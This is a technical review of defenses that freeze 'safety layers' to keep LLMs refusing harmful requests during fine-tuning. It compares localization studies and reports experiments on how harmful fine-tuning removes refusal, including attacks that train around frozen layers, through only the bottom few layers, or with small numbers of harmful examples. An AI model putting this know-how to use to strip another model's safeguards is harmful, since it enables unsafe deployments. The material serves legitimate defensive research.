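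A transition depth of 15 reflects the combined effect of layers 0–15, not layer 15 alone, because the copied state contains everything those layers have added to the residual stream. The layers above also matter. Earlier research had found a single direction in the residual stream that mediates refusal, and Lee and colleagues report that erasing this direction at the final layer alone eliminates refusal in the original model. The last layers to write this direction are above the transition depth in two of the models they examined and below it in two others.

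Models also differ in how much refusal a single direction in the copied state can restore. When Lee and colleagues restored only the main direction of difference between the two models' states, OLMo-2-13B recovered at least 89% of the refusal that the full state had restored. Llama-3.1-8B recovered between 0% and 39%, depending on the run and layer. A defense that protects only one direction might therefore work for OLMo-2-13B but not for Llama-3.1-8B.

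### Why the methods disagree

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, introduced AlignGuard-LoRA, which splits each LoRA update into an "alignment-critical" part and a part for the new task. In a 30-layer model, they found the alignment-critical updates concentrated near the output, in layers 25–30 (apparently counting from 1), and the task updates in layers 12–20.

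They make the split with the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[ ∇L ∇Lᵀ ]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Its leading directions are those in which a small change in the weights affects the loss most. Das and colleagues compute it from the loss on the new task, then check that updates along the leading directions also reduce correct refusals. So their map shows where a fine-tuning update contains components that can harm refusal, which is a different matter from where the original model produces refusal. Since upper layers usually change most in ordinary fine-tuning, a map based on updates may point there for reasons unrelated to safety.

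The answers line up as follows:

| Method | What it measures | Model | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layers | Gap between prompt types, then refusals after scaling a band | Llama-3-8B | 6–12 |
| SLDR | Refusals after scaling one layer | Llama-3.1-8B | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 |
| Panacea | Size of an optimized perturbation | Llama-3.1-8B | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 |
| Targeted Vaccine | Gradients from harmful data | Llama-3.1-8B | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 |
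| Surgery | Attention-head statistic | Llama-3.1-8B | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Activation patching | Depth at which the original state restores refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | Transition at 15–17 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | Parts of an update that affect refusal | A 30-layer model | 25–30 |

Some of these results are compatible. A model could begin to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones around layer 6, mostly separate them by layer 13, and have a hidden state at layer 15 that is enough to make the remaining layers produce a refusal. The hidden-state gap, SLDR and patching results for the Llama models all fit this account. A large gradient at layer 0 also fits, because a change there passes through every later layer. But a provider has to choose one set of layers to freeze, and a set based on Surgery would share no layers with one based on SLDR.

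### Do different prompts lead to the same region?

Li, Su and colleagues argue that a useful safety region has to meet three conditions: (1) changing it should affect the model's safety, (2) changing it should not affect other abilities, and (3) different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same region. Earlier work had tested the first two to some extent, so they focused on the third.

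They took four published methods that work at different scales. One scores individual weights, in two versions called SNIP and Wanda. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of weight matrices, NLSR selects weights inside LoRA matrices, and the fourth is the layer method of Li, Yao and colleagues. They ran each of the first three on ten datasets and measured the overlap by intersection over union:

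IoU = (number of components in all ten selections) / (number in at least one)

For example, if three datasets led to layers 6–12, 8–13 and 9–16, the shared layers would be 9–12 and the combined range 6–16, so the ratio would be 4/11, or 0.36. The ratio is 1 when the selections are identical. The researchers also repeated the measurement after removing every component they had found to be important for harmless instructions using the same method.

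| Method | Overlap | Overlap after removing utility-related parts |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Most of these numbers are far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common, whereas SNIP's selections of that size overlapped by 0.28 or 0.29 in the two Llama-2 models. The methods therefore detect something that recurs across datasets. But the model also needs many of the recurring weights for ordinary requests, which is why the overlap drops so far in the last column. Freezing those weights would hinder the customer's task as well as the attack.

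The overlap also depends on how varied the datasets are. Nine of the ten sets came from one source. When Li, Su and colleagues added the sets one by one for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the region seemed to stabilize, and the last of the nine reduced the overlap by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the differently sourced set last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. A developer who resampled a single collection of prompts would have wrongly concluded that the region was stable.

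They then built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, the closer two categories were in meaning, the more their regions overlapped (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). The relationship was weaker with SafeNeuron (0.12 to 0.28). So a region that SNIP or Wanda finds from cybercrime prompts may omit weights that matter for refusing questions about drugs.

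This study is weaker evidence against layer freezing than its title might suggest. Two sets of weights can both lie entirely within layers 6–12 without sharing any weights, so low overlap among weights does not show that the important layers differ. The direct evidence about layers is the failed replication of the bands. Li, Su and colleagues also say they tested the methods' consistency and do not dispute that protecting a region can work in particular settings.

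### From locating refusal to defending it

Even if a study correctly showed that layers 6–12 of Llama-3-8B compute refusal, freezing them would protect refusal only if training could not produce compliance through the other 25 layers. None of the localization methods tests whether it can.

Activation patching cannot show how a model's upper layers would have changed if its lower layers had been frozen during the attack. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the attack changed layers throughout the network, but the damaged model refused again when patching restored the original state at the transition depth. The changes in the upper layers were evidently not enough to remove refusal on their own. However, the attack trained all the layers together, so it did not need to remove refusal through the upper layers alone.

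Lee and colleagues' probe results point to another gap in the argument. They trained the probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to the damaged one. Across six models attacked with 100 harmful examples, it still separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, although the models hardly ever refused. The hidden-state gap that Li, Yao and colleagues start from measures this same internal distinction. Freezing the layers where it emerges may protect something that the attack leaves mostly intact anyway, while other layers change so that it no longer leads to refusal.

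Researchers studying factual knowledge had already encountered this problem. Causal tracing is a form of patching that locates where a model recalls a fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands. Model editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a different answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that editing did not work best in the layer that tracing had identified, though that layer had seemed the natural choice. Lee and colleagues write that a localization can be right about where a model computes something and still "name no place to intervene".

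Tracing restores a state without changing the weights, so it identifies a place that carries the fact in the current model. An edit can succeed at any layer where changing the weights alters the final answer, whether before or after the traced layer. Harmful fine-tuning is similar, except that the attacker's training run searches for a workable change across every layer it is allowed to alter. A defender who freezes the traced layers therefore also has to block every workable change in the other layers.

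## Freezing layers in a fine-tuning run the provider controls

A provider that runs the training can freeze some layers, fine-tune the others on the customer's data, and check whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests. In published tests, freezing layers has worked well with ordinary data and has also worked with a handful of harmful examples. In the most closely studied model, it fails when the number of harmful examples reaches somewhere between 10 and 15.

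### The procedure

1. Choose the layers to freeze, using a localization test on the same model that the customer wants to train. The depths vary too much between models to borrow them.
2. Set the mask m_l to 0 for those layers. In a LoRA job, give them no trainable matrices.
3. Train the remaining layers on the customer's data.
4. Compare the frozen weights with the originals to confirm that they are identical.
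5. Test the finished model on harmful prompts, on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and on the customer's task.

Step 4 is there because a masked gradient does not always hold a weight still. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

θ := θ − η (m g + λθ)

If θ is −0.20, η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, a step with m = 0 still moves the weight to −0.1998. To prevent this drift, the program has to leave frozen parameters out of the update altogether.

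Freezing saves some computation, but the amount depends on which layers the provider freezes, because gradients are computed from the output layer back toward the input. If layers 0–17 are frozen, the calculation can stop at layer 18. If layers 6–12 are frozen, it still has to pass through them to reach layers 0–5, so the provider saves only the work of updating the frozen layers.

### Freezing a middle band

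*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* turned this procedure into a method called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). It freezes the middle band of layers identified by the paper's angle and scaling tests and trains all the others in full. In the four models with published bands, the frozen band is 16% of the layers in Phi-3-mini, 22% in Llama-3-8B, 28% in Llama-2-7b-chat and 33% in gemma-2b-it. The paper reports that SPPFT preserves safety significantly better than full fine-tuning, while maintaining performance and using less computing. Lee and colleagues, whose own experiments are mostly unfavorable to layer freezing, also say that SPPFT largely preserves refusal where full fine-tuning destroys it.

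The training data in those tests were either ordinary instructions and answers or backdoor data, which train a model to misbehave when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the prompt. Ordinary data don't reward compliance with harmful requests, so they erode refusal only as a side effect. Backdoor data reward bad behavior, but only when the trigger is present. Neither trains a model against refusing as directly as plain harmful requests with compliant answers do. When Lee and colleagues trained on 100 such requests and answers, the published bands protected refusal no better than other bands of the same width. SPPFT's results are therefore good evidence about accidental damage from a customer's ordinary data but weak evidence about damage from harmful examples.

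Another problem for a provider that wants to use SPPFT is that its band boundaries failed to replicate. The provider could treat the published band as a first guess and run the same job twice, once with that band frozen and once with an equally wide band frozen elsewhere in the network. If the model still refuses harmful requests after both runs, the exact boundaries don't matter for that customer.

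### Freezing the lowest layers

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tried freezing against a harder kind of data. They used the obedience data from Qi and colleagues' study, ten identity-shifting examples that teach the model that it is an absolutely obedient agent. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, they measured its jailbreak rate, the share of harmful requests on which its safeguards failed, using requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection.

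| Layers frozen | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.80% |
| Bottom three | 79.61% |
| Bottom six | 1.15% |

Freezing six of the 32 layers kept almost all the refusals, but freezing three barely helped.

They explain why the bottom layers matter with an experiment on an artificial task. They trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. But the facts were still in the model, since after brief retraining on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. They call this "spurious forgetting", meaning that the model keeps the knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task. Refusal behaved the same way in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where ten examples of refusals brought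 safety back from 0% to about 99%.

In the biography model, the changes in internal states seemed to start in the bottom layers and spread upward. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, but the model still lost more than half of its original accuracy. The best of the other methods that stored no old data reached 22%. Zheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it covers stacks of linear layers without attention or MLPs, so it supports the explanation only loosely.

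The refusal result comes from one model and one kind of data. Going from three frozen layers to six both extends the freeze upward and leaves fewer weights to train, and the three rates are not enough to separate those effects. The published SPPFT band for Llama-2-7b-chat, layers 6–14, gives another reason to doubt that this model's refusals are located in the bottom six layers. The two sets of layers do not overlap, yet freezing either one preserved safety, though against different data. Mild training pressure may be easy to block by freezing any of several sets of layers.

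### Freezing neurons

Freezing a whole layer also freezes weights that have nothing to do with refusal. Li and Kim (2024) argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that a defender can freeze much less. They hypothesize that safety training teaches a model that could already carry out a harmful request to choose whether to do so, and gives it a few standard ways of refusing. Such a simple choice should depend on few of the model's components.

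They looked for these components by removing neurons and input channels and testing what the model lost. They then sorted the components by whether they served only safety, only general ability, both, or neither. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the 1.3% of components that served only safety raised the success rate of harmful requests without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell by only 1.3 points. Removing the 14.8% that served neither left the success rate almost unchanged, at 19%.

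Li and Kim freeze about 7.5% of the components during fine-tuning and report that the model keeps its safety while learning new tasks. Only 1.3% of the components serve safety alone, so most of the frozen ones presumably help with general tasks too. Even a freeze aimed at single neurons may therefore interfere somewhat with the customer's task, as with the weight-level safety regions in the replication study.

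*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of a model's parameters, that they are mostly in the attention parts, and that the first several layers are responsible for keeping the model safe. Its method for downstream training, RSN-Tune, separates these neurons from the "foundation neurons" that support general abilities. This is meant to let a customer's task change the foundation neurons without disturbing the safety neurons. The safety neurons also differ by language, so a provider that locates them with English prompts and then trains on a customer's Korean data may be protecting the wrong ones.

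Both methods address the loss of safety when a model adapts to a new task. They are attractive because they leave so much of the model trainable, but with so little frozen, training on harmful data can also change more of the weights.

### How many harmful examples a freeze can withstand

Lee and colleagues measured where freezing stops working. They froze every layer from 0 to roughly the transition depth (layers 0–17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and trained LoRA adapters on the layers above. As a control, they ran a matched freeze of the same number of layers at the other end of the network. If both freezes protect refusal equally well, the protection comes from training fewer layers rather than from which layers are frozen.

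The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench after training on harmful examples alone. The ranges cover up to three training runs per model.

| Model | Harmful examples | Before training | No freeze | Lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
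| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze kept refusal close to its original level and the matched freeze did not, so the position of the frozen layers clearly mattered. Tulu lost between about half and four fifths of its refusals with the freeze, and almost all of them with the matched freeze. In Qwen, the freeze preserved more refusals on average than the matched freeze, though the ranges overlap.

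Lee and colleagues call the Yi result uninterpretable because the matched freeze worked nearly as well. Their main test froze 40 of Yi's 48 layers, and a freeze that large may weaken a ten-example attack whichever layers it covers. A provider would still benefit from the 85–93%, but it has no evidence that the localization contributed anything. The OLMo-2-13B test was uninformative because neither 5 nor 10 harmful examples removed the model's refusals even without a freeze.

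The freeze in Llama still worked with 10 harmful examples but failed with 25, while the freeze in OLMo-2-7B still worked with 25. A provider cannot apply one model's limit on harmful examples to another model, even when both have 32 layers and similar sizes.

Real customer data would normally be a mixture, so Lee and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples, a few harmful and the rest ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

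| Harmful share | Layers frozen | Refusal rate | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0–10% | 78–94% |
| 5% | 0–17 | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 5% | Matched freeze | 2–6% | 80–90% |
| 15% | None | 0–2% | 82–98% |
| 15% | 0–17 | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35% | None | 0–2% | 98–100% |
| 35% | 0–17 | 0–4% | 64–86% |

At 5%, the freeze prevented most of the damage. The harmful score was 4–5% before training, so even the best frozen run gave somewhat more unsafe answers than the original model. At 15%, refusal was nearly gone. The harmful score was still lower than without the freeze, but about half of the answers were unsafe.

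Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data are a few percent harmful by accident. That is true of their 100-example sets, in which 5% means five examples. It may not hold for larger datasets, because their two experiments together suggest that the limit depends on the number of harmful examples rather than the percentage. The freeze held with 5 or 10 harmful examples, even when they made up all the data. It failed with 15, 25 and 35, even though the 15 were only 15% of the data. A much larger quantity of benign data might dilute the harmful examples enough to change this, but that would need to be tested.

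### The cost to the customer's task

Researchers disagree about how much freezing costs. The SPPFT paper reports that performance holds up, whereas *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* objects that methods which freeze safety-critical parameters inherently limit how far a model can adapt. The mixed-data experiment provides some numbers. Lee and colleagues measured the loss on reference answers that they had kept out of training, where lower is better. These are the results with 5% harmful data:

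| Layers frozen | Task loss |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1.942 |
| None | 1.441–1.532 |
| 0–17 | 1.524–1.562 |
| Matched freeze | 1.350–1.369 |

Training with layers 0–17 frozen lowered the loss by 0.40, about seven eighths of the 0.46 reduction from training without a freeze (both figures use the midpoint of each range). The frozen run also didn't make the model overcautious. Afterward, the model refused none of the harmless test prompts, compared with 6% before training.

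The matched freeze did better on the task than either of the others, although it trained only layers 0–13. This agrees with the earlier finding that the lower half of a Llama model is better for learning school mathematics. The model may also have memorized less of the small dataset because it had fewer trainable layers. Consistent with this, in a separate full fine-tuning test, the model with its upper layers frozen fit its training data worse than the unrestricted model. Under either explanation, the freeze that protects refusal in this model locks layers that are useful for learning the task.

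A reduction of one eighth is probably near the low end. Alpaca consists of general instructions, which a chat model can mostly follow already, and a customer who needs the model to learn a new kind of reasoning could lose much more. The quality of a model's own answers can also decline with little change in its loss on reference answers. When Lee and colleagues repaired damaged adapters by deleting part of the update, the models kept 98% of their improvement in loss but only 28% of their improvement in word overlap with the reference answers. They did not report word overlap for the freeze.

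### A customer dataset with accidental contamination

Suppose a company asks a provider to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 tutoring conversations. Some come from a public forum, and a few of those contain harmful requests with compliant answers. The provider reads a random sample of 200 conversations and finds that six (3%) are harmful.

At a rate of 3%, the 1,000 examples would include about 30 harmful ones, twice the number at which the freeze failed, even though 3% is below the 5% at which it worked. The estimate is also rough, since finding six in a sample of 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 6%, or 10 to 60 harmful examples. On this evidence, the provider should not rely on freezing alone.

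The provider could screen the data first. A filter that catches four fifths of the harmful conversations would leave about six, with a plausible range of 2 to 12. The Llama freeze has worked for most of that range, so after filtering, freezing is a reasonable second safeguard against the conversations the filter missed.

The provider would then decide how large a drop in refusal it will accept and train two versions on the filtered data, one with layers 0–17 frozen and one with no layers frozen. If the unfrozen version stays within that limit, the provider can serve it and avoid any loss of tutoring quality from freezing. If only the frozen version does, the provider can serve that one if its tutoring is good enough. If both fail, the provider can clean the data further or add examples of refusals, then train again. It has to test the exact model it plans to serve, because refusal in the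 frozen runs at 5% varied from 74% to 92% between random seeds.

The tutoring check could be the harder one to pass, because the frozen version can learn only in layers 18–31, and mathematics training confined to the upper layers of a similar Llama model worked poorly. The provider could unfreeze some lower layers to recover accuracy, but it would then have to measure refusal again, because the limit of about ten harmful examples comes from tests with layers 0–17 frozen.

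All of this assumes the contamination is accidental. In the 100-example tests, freezing mostly worked at one level of contamination but failed with only ten more harmful examples.

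## Attackers who train around the frozen layers

The Llama-3.1-8B freeze stops working at 10 to 15 harmful examples, and an attacker can upload far more. As more data pushes the model toward compliance, training produces that compliance by changing whichever weights the provider left trainable. Researchers had seen this by 2024, with individually frozen weights and with data that contained nothing harmful.

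### An early warning from frozen weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the individual weights that refusal depends on in two Llama-2 chat models. For each weight w, they estimated how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if w were zero:

I(w) = average of | w · ∂L/∂w |

They computed the same score on ordinary instructions and selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Setting fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 0 to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

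If so few weights matter, freezing them looks like a cheap defense. To test it, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They froze much more than 3%. They count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so subtracting their success rates from 100% gives these refusal rates:

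| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 9% | 6% |
| 10% | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 19% | 60% | 9% | 6% |
| 29% | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| 48% | 66% | 9% | 6% |
| 67% | 77% | 15% | 11% |

Freezing weights helped somewhat when the attacker fine-tuned on ten examples. With 50 or 100 examples, freezing almost half of the weights made no difference, and freezing two thirds preserved only a few more refusals.

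Training could evidently make a model comply with harmful requests without changing the weights that mattered most for refusal. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

They took this idea from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text. The weights that promoted toxic words hardly changed. Instead, many tiny changes across the layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated those weights less. Harmful fine-tuning may similarly bypass the weights that produce refusals.

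The result is hard to reconcile with Li and Kim's report that freezing about 7.5% of the components in the same model preserved its safety. Li and Kim froze whole neurons and input channels, while Wei and colleagues froze single weights scattered through every matrix, leaving neighboring weights trainable. That may explain why the results differ, but neither group tested the other's selection.

### One hundred harmful examples

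Freezing whole layers leaves no trainable weights inside the protected region. Lee and colleagues repeated their freezing test on six models with 100 harmful requests and compliant answers. They again froze every layer up to roughly the transition depth, used a matched freeze as the control, and ran each attack three times.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal after, with freeze | Harmful score, no freeze | Harmful score, with freeze | Harmful score, matched freeze |
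|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

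Refusal disappeared in all six models. The freeze still lowered the harmful score in every model, in most cases by more than the matched freeze did, so protecting the lower layers had some effect. About 30% of the answers from the frozen runs were neither explicit refusals nor unsafe, compared with 7% without the freeze. Two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked to teach people how to harass others online, the attacked Llama model recommended being kind instead.

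This is still far from adequate protection. Even in OLMo-2-13B, which had the best result, training raised the share of unsafe answers from zero to between a quarter and two thirds. In Llama, about nine in ten answers were unsafe after training.

To check whether LoRA explained the failure, Lee and colleagues fully fine-tuned the unfrozen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal again fell to 0–1%, with a harmful score of 67–85%. They also fully fine-tuned four other models with their published SPPFT bands frozen. All four had refused at least 93% of the prompts before fine-tuning, but refusal ended at 0–1% in Llama-3-8B, 0–10% in Llama-2-7b-chat, 1–5% in Phi-3-mini and 12–19% in gemma-2b-it. The published position added little in Gemma, since freezing an equally wide band higher up left refusal at 4–15%.

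The attacker in these experiments knows about the freeze but just continues training the remaining layers. In a fine-tuning service, a customer would not need to know which layers the provider had frozen, because the provider's own training program would make the changes in the others. A more determined attacker could also choose data to suit the trainable layers, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

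All the attacks use the same training objective, predicting a compliant answer word by word, and the same collection of harmful examples. The models tested have at most 14 billion parameters and come from four pretrained families. Much larger models might resist better. For the models tested, however, these limits do little to weaken the evidence against the defense, because one successful attack is enough to show that freezing a given set of layers does not prevent harmful fine-tuning.

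### The transition moves above the boundary

When Lee and colleagues patched the original state into the damaged Llama model at layer 15, the model's upper layers still produced refusals. It was therefore reasonable to hope that protecting the lower layers would be enough.

To see what the attack did instead, they froze progressively more of the network, repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, and measured the transition depth again:

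| Layers frozen in Llama-3.1-8B | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Freezing layers 0–17 guarantees part of this pattern. The attacked model and the original compute identical states up to layer 17 for the same text, so copying a state across at any of those layers changes nothing, and the transition has to be higher up. It could have moved only to layer 18, but copying in the original state at layers 18, 21 or 24 restored almost no refusals, and recovery began only at layer 27 or 28. The attack had trained layers near the top of the network to turn a state that used to produce a refusal into one that produced compliance.

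When only layers 0–5 were frozen, the transition stayed at layer 15, though it could have moved to any layer above 5. It seems to form at that depth unless the layers there are frozen, in which case it forms in the upper layers.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the new location by patching in the other direction, copying states into the original model from the model attacked with layers 0–17 frozen. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced refusal from 93–95% to zero. States from a model trained on harmless data left refusal at 70–85% at the same layers, so most of the effect came from the harmful training. Copying a state from layer 12, which was frozen, had no effect.

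The changes also became more concentrated. With layers 0–27 frozen, the total update was 55% as large as in the unrestricted attack, but the average change per trainable matrix was 57% larger.

The transition landed ten layers above the boundary only in Llama. In the other five models, it landed two to nine layers above the boundary, and some of the shifts were small. In Tulu, it moved from layer 15 to 17. In one of the three OLMo-2-7B runs, it was at layer 18 both with and without the freeze, so the frozen layers did not reach the transition in that run. Llama is also the only model tested with the full series of boundaries. In all six models, training the layers above the boundary was enough to remove refusal.

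### How a frozen layer loses its effect

Retrained layers can cancel a frozen layer's output or change its input, as a toy model with three layers shows. Layer 0 writes a number h, which measures how harmful the request seems. Layer 1 reads h and adds 4h to a refusal score, and layer 2 adds its own contribution r. The model refuses if

4h + r > c

where c is the score for complying. The defender freezes layer 1, which fixes the 4. Each row after the first shows one change that defeats the freeze:

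| What training changes | h | Layer 1 writes | r | Refusal score | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Refuses |
| Layer 2 cancels the refusal signal | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 3 | Complies |
| Layer 2 strengthens compliance | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 | Complies |
| Layer 0 hides the harm | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | Complies |

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The models learned this during pretraining, so an attacker does not have to train cancellation from scratch.

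This correction is clearest in the first two thirds of the layers, below the depth where the attack on the frozen Llama took effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late MLPs lower the probability of whichever next token is currently most likely, and that when one attention layer is disabled, another compensates. None of these experiments involved refusal, so they make cancellation plausible but don't show that harmful fine-tuning uses it.

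The best evidence that compliance can overtake an intact refusal signal comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which studies damage from benign data. It converts the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, as it had before, but the score for compliance words now rose earlier and ended higher. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, starting each answer with a fixed apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% with no change to the weights, so the model could evidently still refuse.

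The same paper reports that copying in the original model's state at the final layer restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusal and compliance scores. It concludes that the final layer is the main cause of the damage. The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because a patch after the last layer should restore refusal wherever the damage occurred. Lee and colleagues use such a patch only as an upper bound.

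An attack from below changes the inputs to the frozen layers. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, studied this problem outside safety, starting with an image classifier where the connections from trainable units into frozen ones could be cut. Freezing carefully chosen units preserved the old task much better than freezing random ones when those connections were cut, but no better when they were open. A transformer's residual stream keeps such connections open. When Aguilar froze all the attention weights of Qwen3-1.7B and taught it 150 invented facts, the model's accuracy on the worst of three general benchmarks fell from 58% to 36%, compared with 26% without any freezing. Guessing would give about 25%.

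Lee and colleagues did not establish which of these changes their attacks relied on. With layers 0–17 frozen, training could not change how the lower layers represented the harm, so it must have changed how the upper layers responded to that information. It may have done so through cancellation, a stronger push toward compliance, or both, and in a real model the change need not be confined to a single refusal score. Training can also bypass a block on particular features through other routes. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report that misalignment they had suppressed during fine-tuning returned after prolonged training.

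### Attacks through only four layers

If an attacker can train layers either above or below the frozen ones, a defender might try to leave as few trainable layers as possible on both sides. Lee and colleagues tested how few an attack needs by making only four layers trainable, either at the bottom of the network or at the top. They again used 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Refusal, bottom four trainable | Harmful score | Refusal, top four trainable | Harmful score |
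|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–3% | 90–94% | 0–1% | 70–75% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–4% | 77–95% | 0–1% | 3–28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5–14% | 50–84% | 10–16% | 4–12% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1–3% | 78–94% | 57–69% | 1–3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16–30% | 60–74% | 1–3% | 0–2% |

Yi-1.5-9B also lost most of its refusals in both tests. Training only the bottom four layers was therefore enough for a damaging attack on every model. About nine in ten of Llama's answers were unsafe, even though 28 of its 32 layers were unchanged. Training layer 0 alone left Llama refusing only 1–3% of harmful prompts, with a harmful score of 88–95%. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreaking of Large Models by Freeze Training*, also found that attacks confined to the lower layers did more damage than attacks confined to the upper ones.

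Defenses that freeze a middle band of layers are vulnerable to attackers who train the layers below it. All four published SPPFT bands start at layer 6 or higher, so they leave the bottom four layers trainable. To block this attack, a defender has to freeze from layer 0 upward, which also freezes the layers that were most useful for learning mathematics in Llama3-8B.

In Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen, the attacks through the top four layers were weaker than the refusal rates suggest. The models stopped refusing explicitly, but the classifier rated most of their answers safe, so the freeze prevented most of the damage as measured by the harmful score. In Llama, the freeze failed on both refusal and harmful score.

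In the full fine-tuning test on Llama, the matched freeze left only layers 0–13 trainable. The resulting model fit the harmful examples much less well than an unrestricted model did, with a training loss of about 0.40 compared with 0.15. It still lost all or nearly all of its refusals, and 96–98% of its answers were unsafe. A provider therefore cannot take a poor fit to suspicious data as a sign that the model still refuses harmful requests.

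### Freezing almost everything

Lee and colleagues left only the last one or two layers trainable. The Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi models still refused only 0–13% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning. The two OLMo models refused more. OLMo-2-7B refused 33–50% with two trainable layers and 66–73% with one. OLMo-2-13B refused 71–78% with two and 90–96% with one, and its harmful score was at most 1% in both cases.

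The position of the trainable layers mattered here as well as their number. When Lee and colleagues made the bottom two layers of OLMo-2-13B trainable instead of the top two, refusal fell to 1–3% and the harmful score rose to 73–86%. They do not explain why the OLMo models resist attacks that train the top layers while Llama does not, so a provider could not predict the result for a new model without running the attack.

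Leaving fewer layers trainable did not reliably make the answers safer, either. Tulu's harmful score was 8–20% with its last two layers trainable but 51–61% with only the last one. Qwen's was at most 3% in both cases, although the model explicitly refused no more than 13% of the prompts.

Freezing layers 0–38 of 40 therefore protects OLMo-2-13B against these 100 examples. But it leaves a customer only one layer to train, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how much of an ordinary task the model could learn that way. The earlier experiments are discouraging, because models learned school mathematics poorly when only their top layers were trained. A provider might accept that limit for a customer who only wants answers in a different format, but the tutoring company's model would probably learn very little about tutoring.

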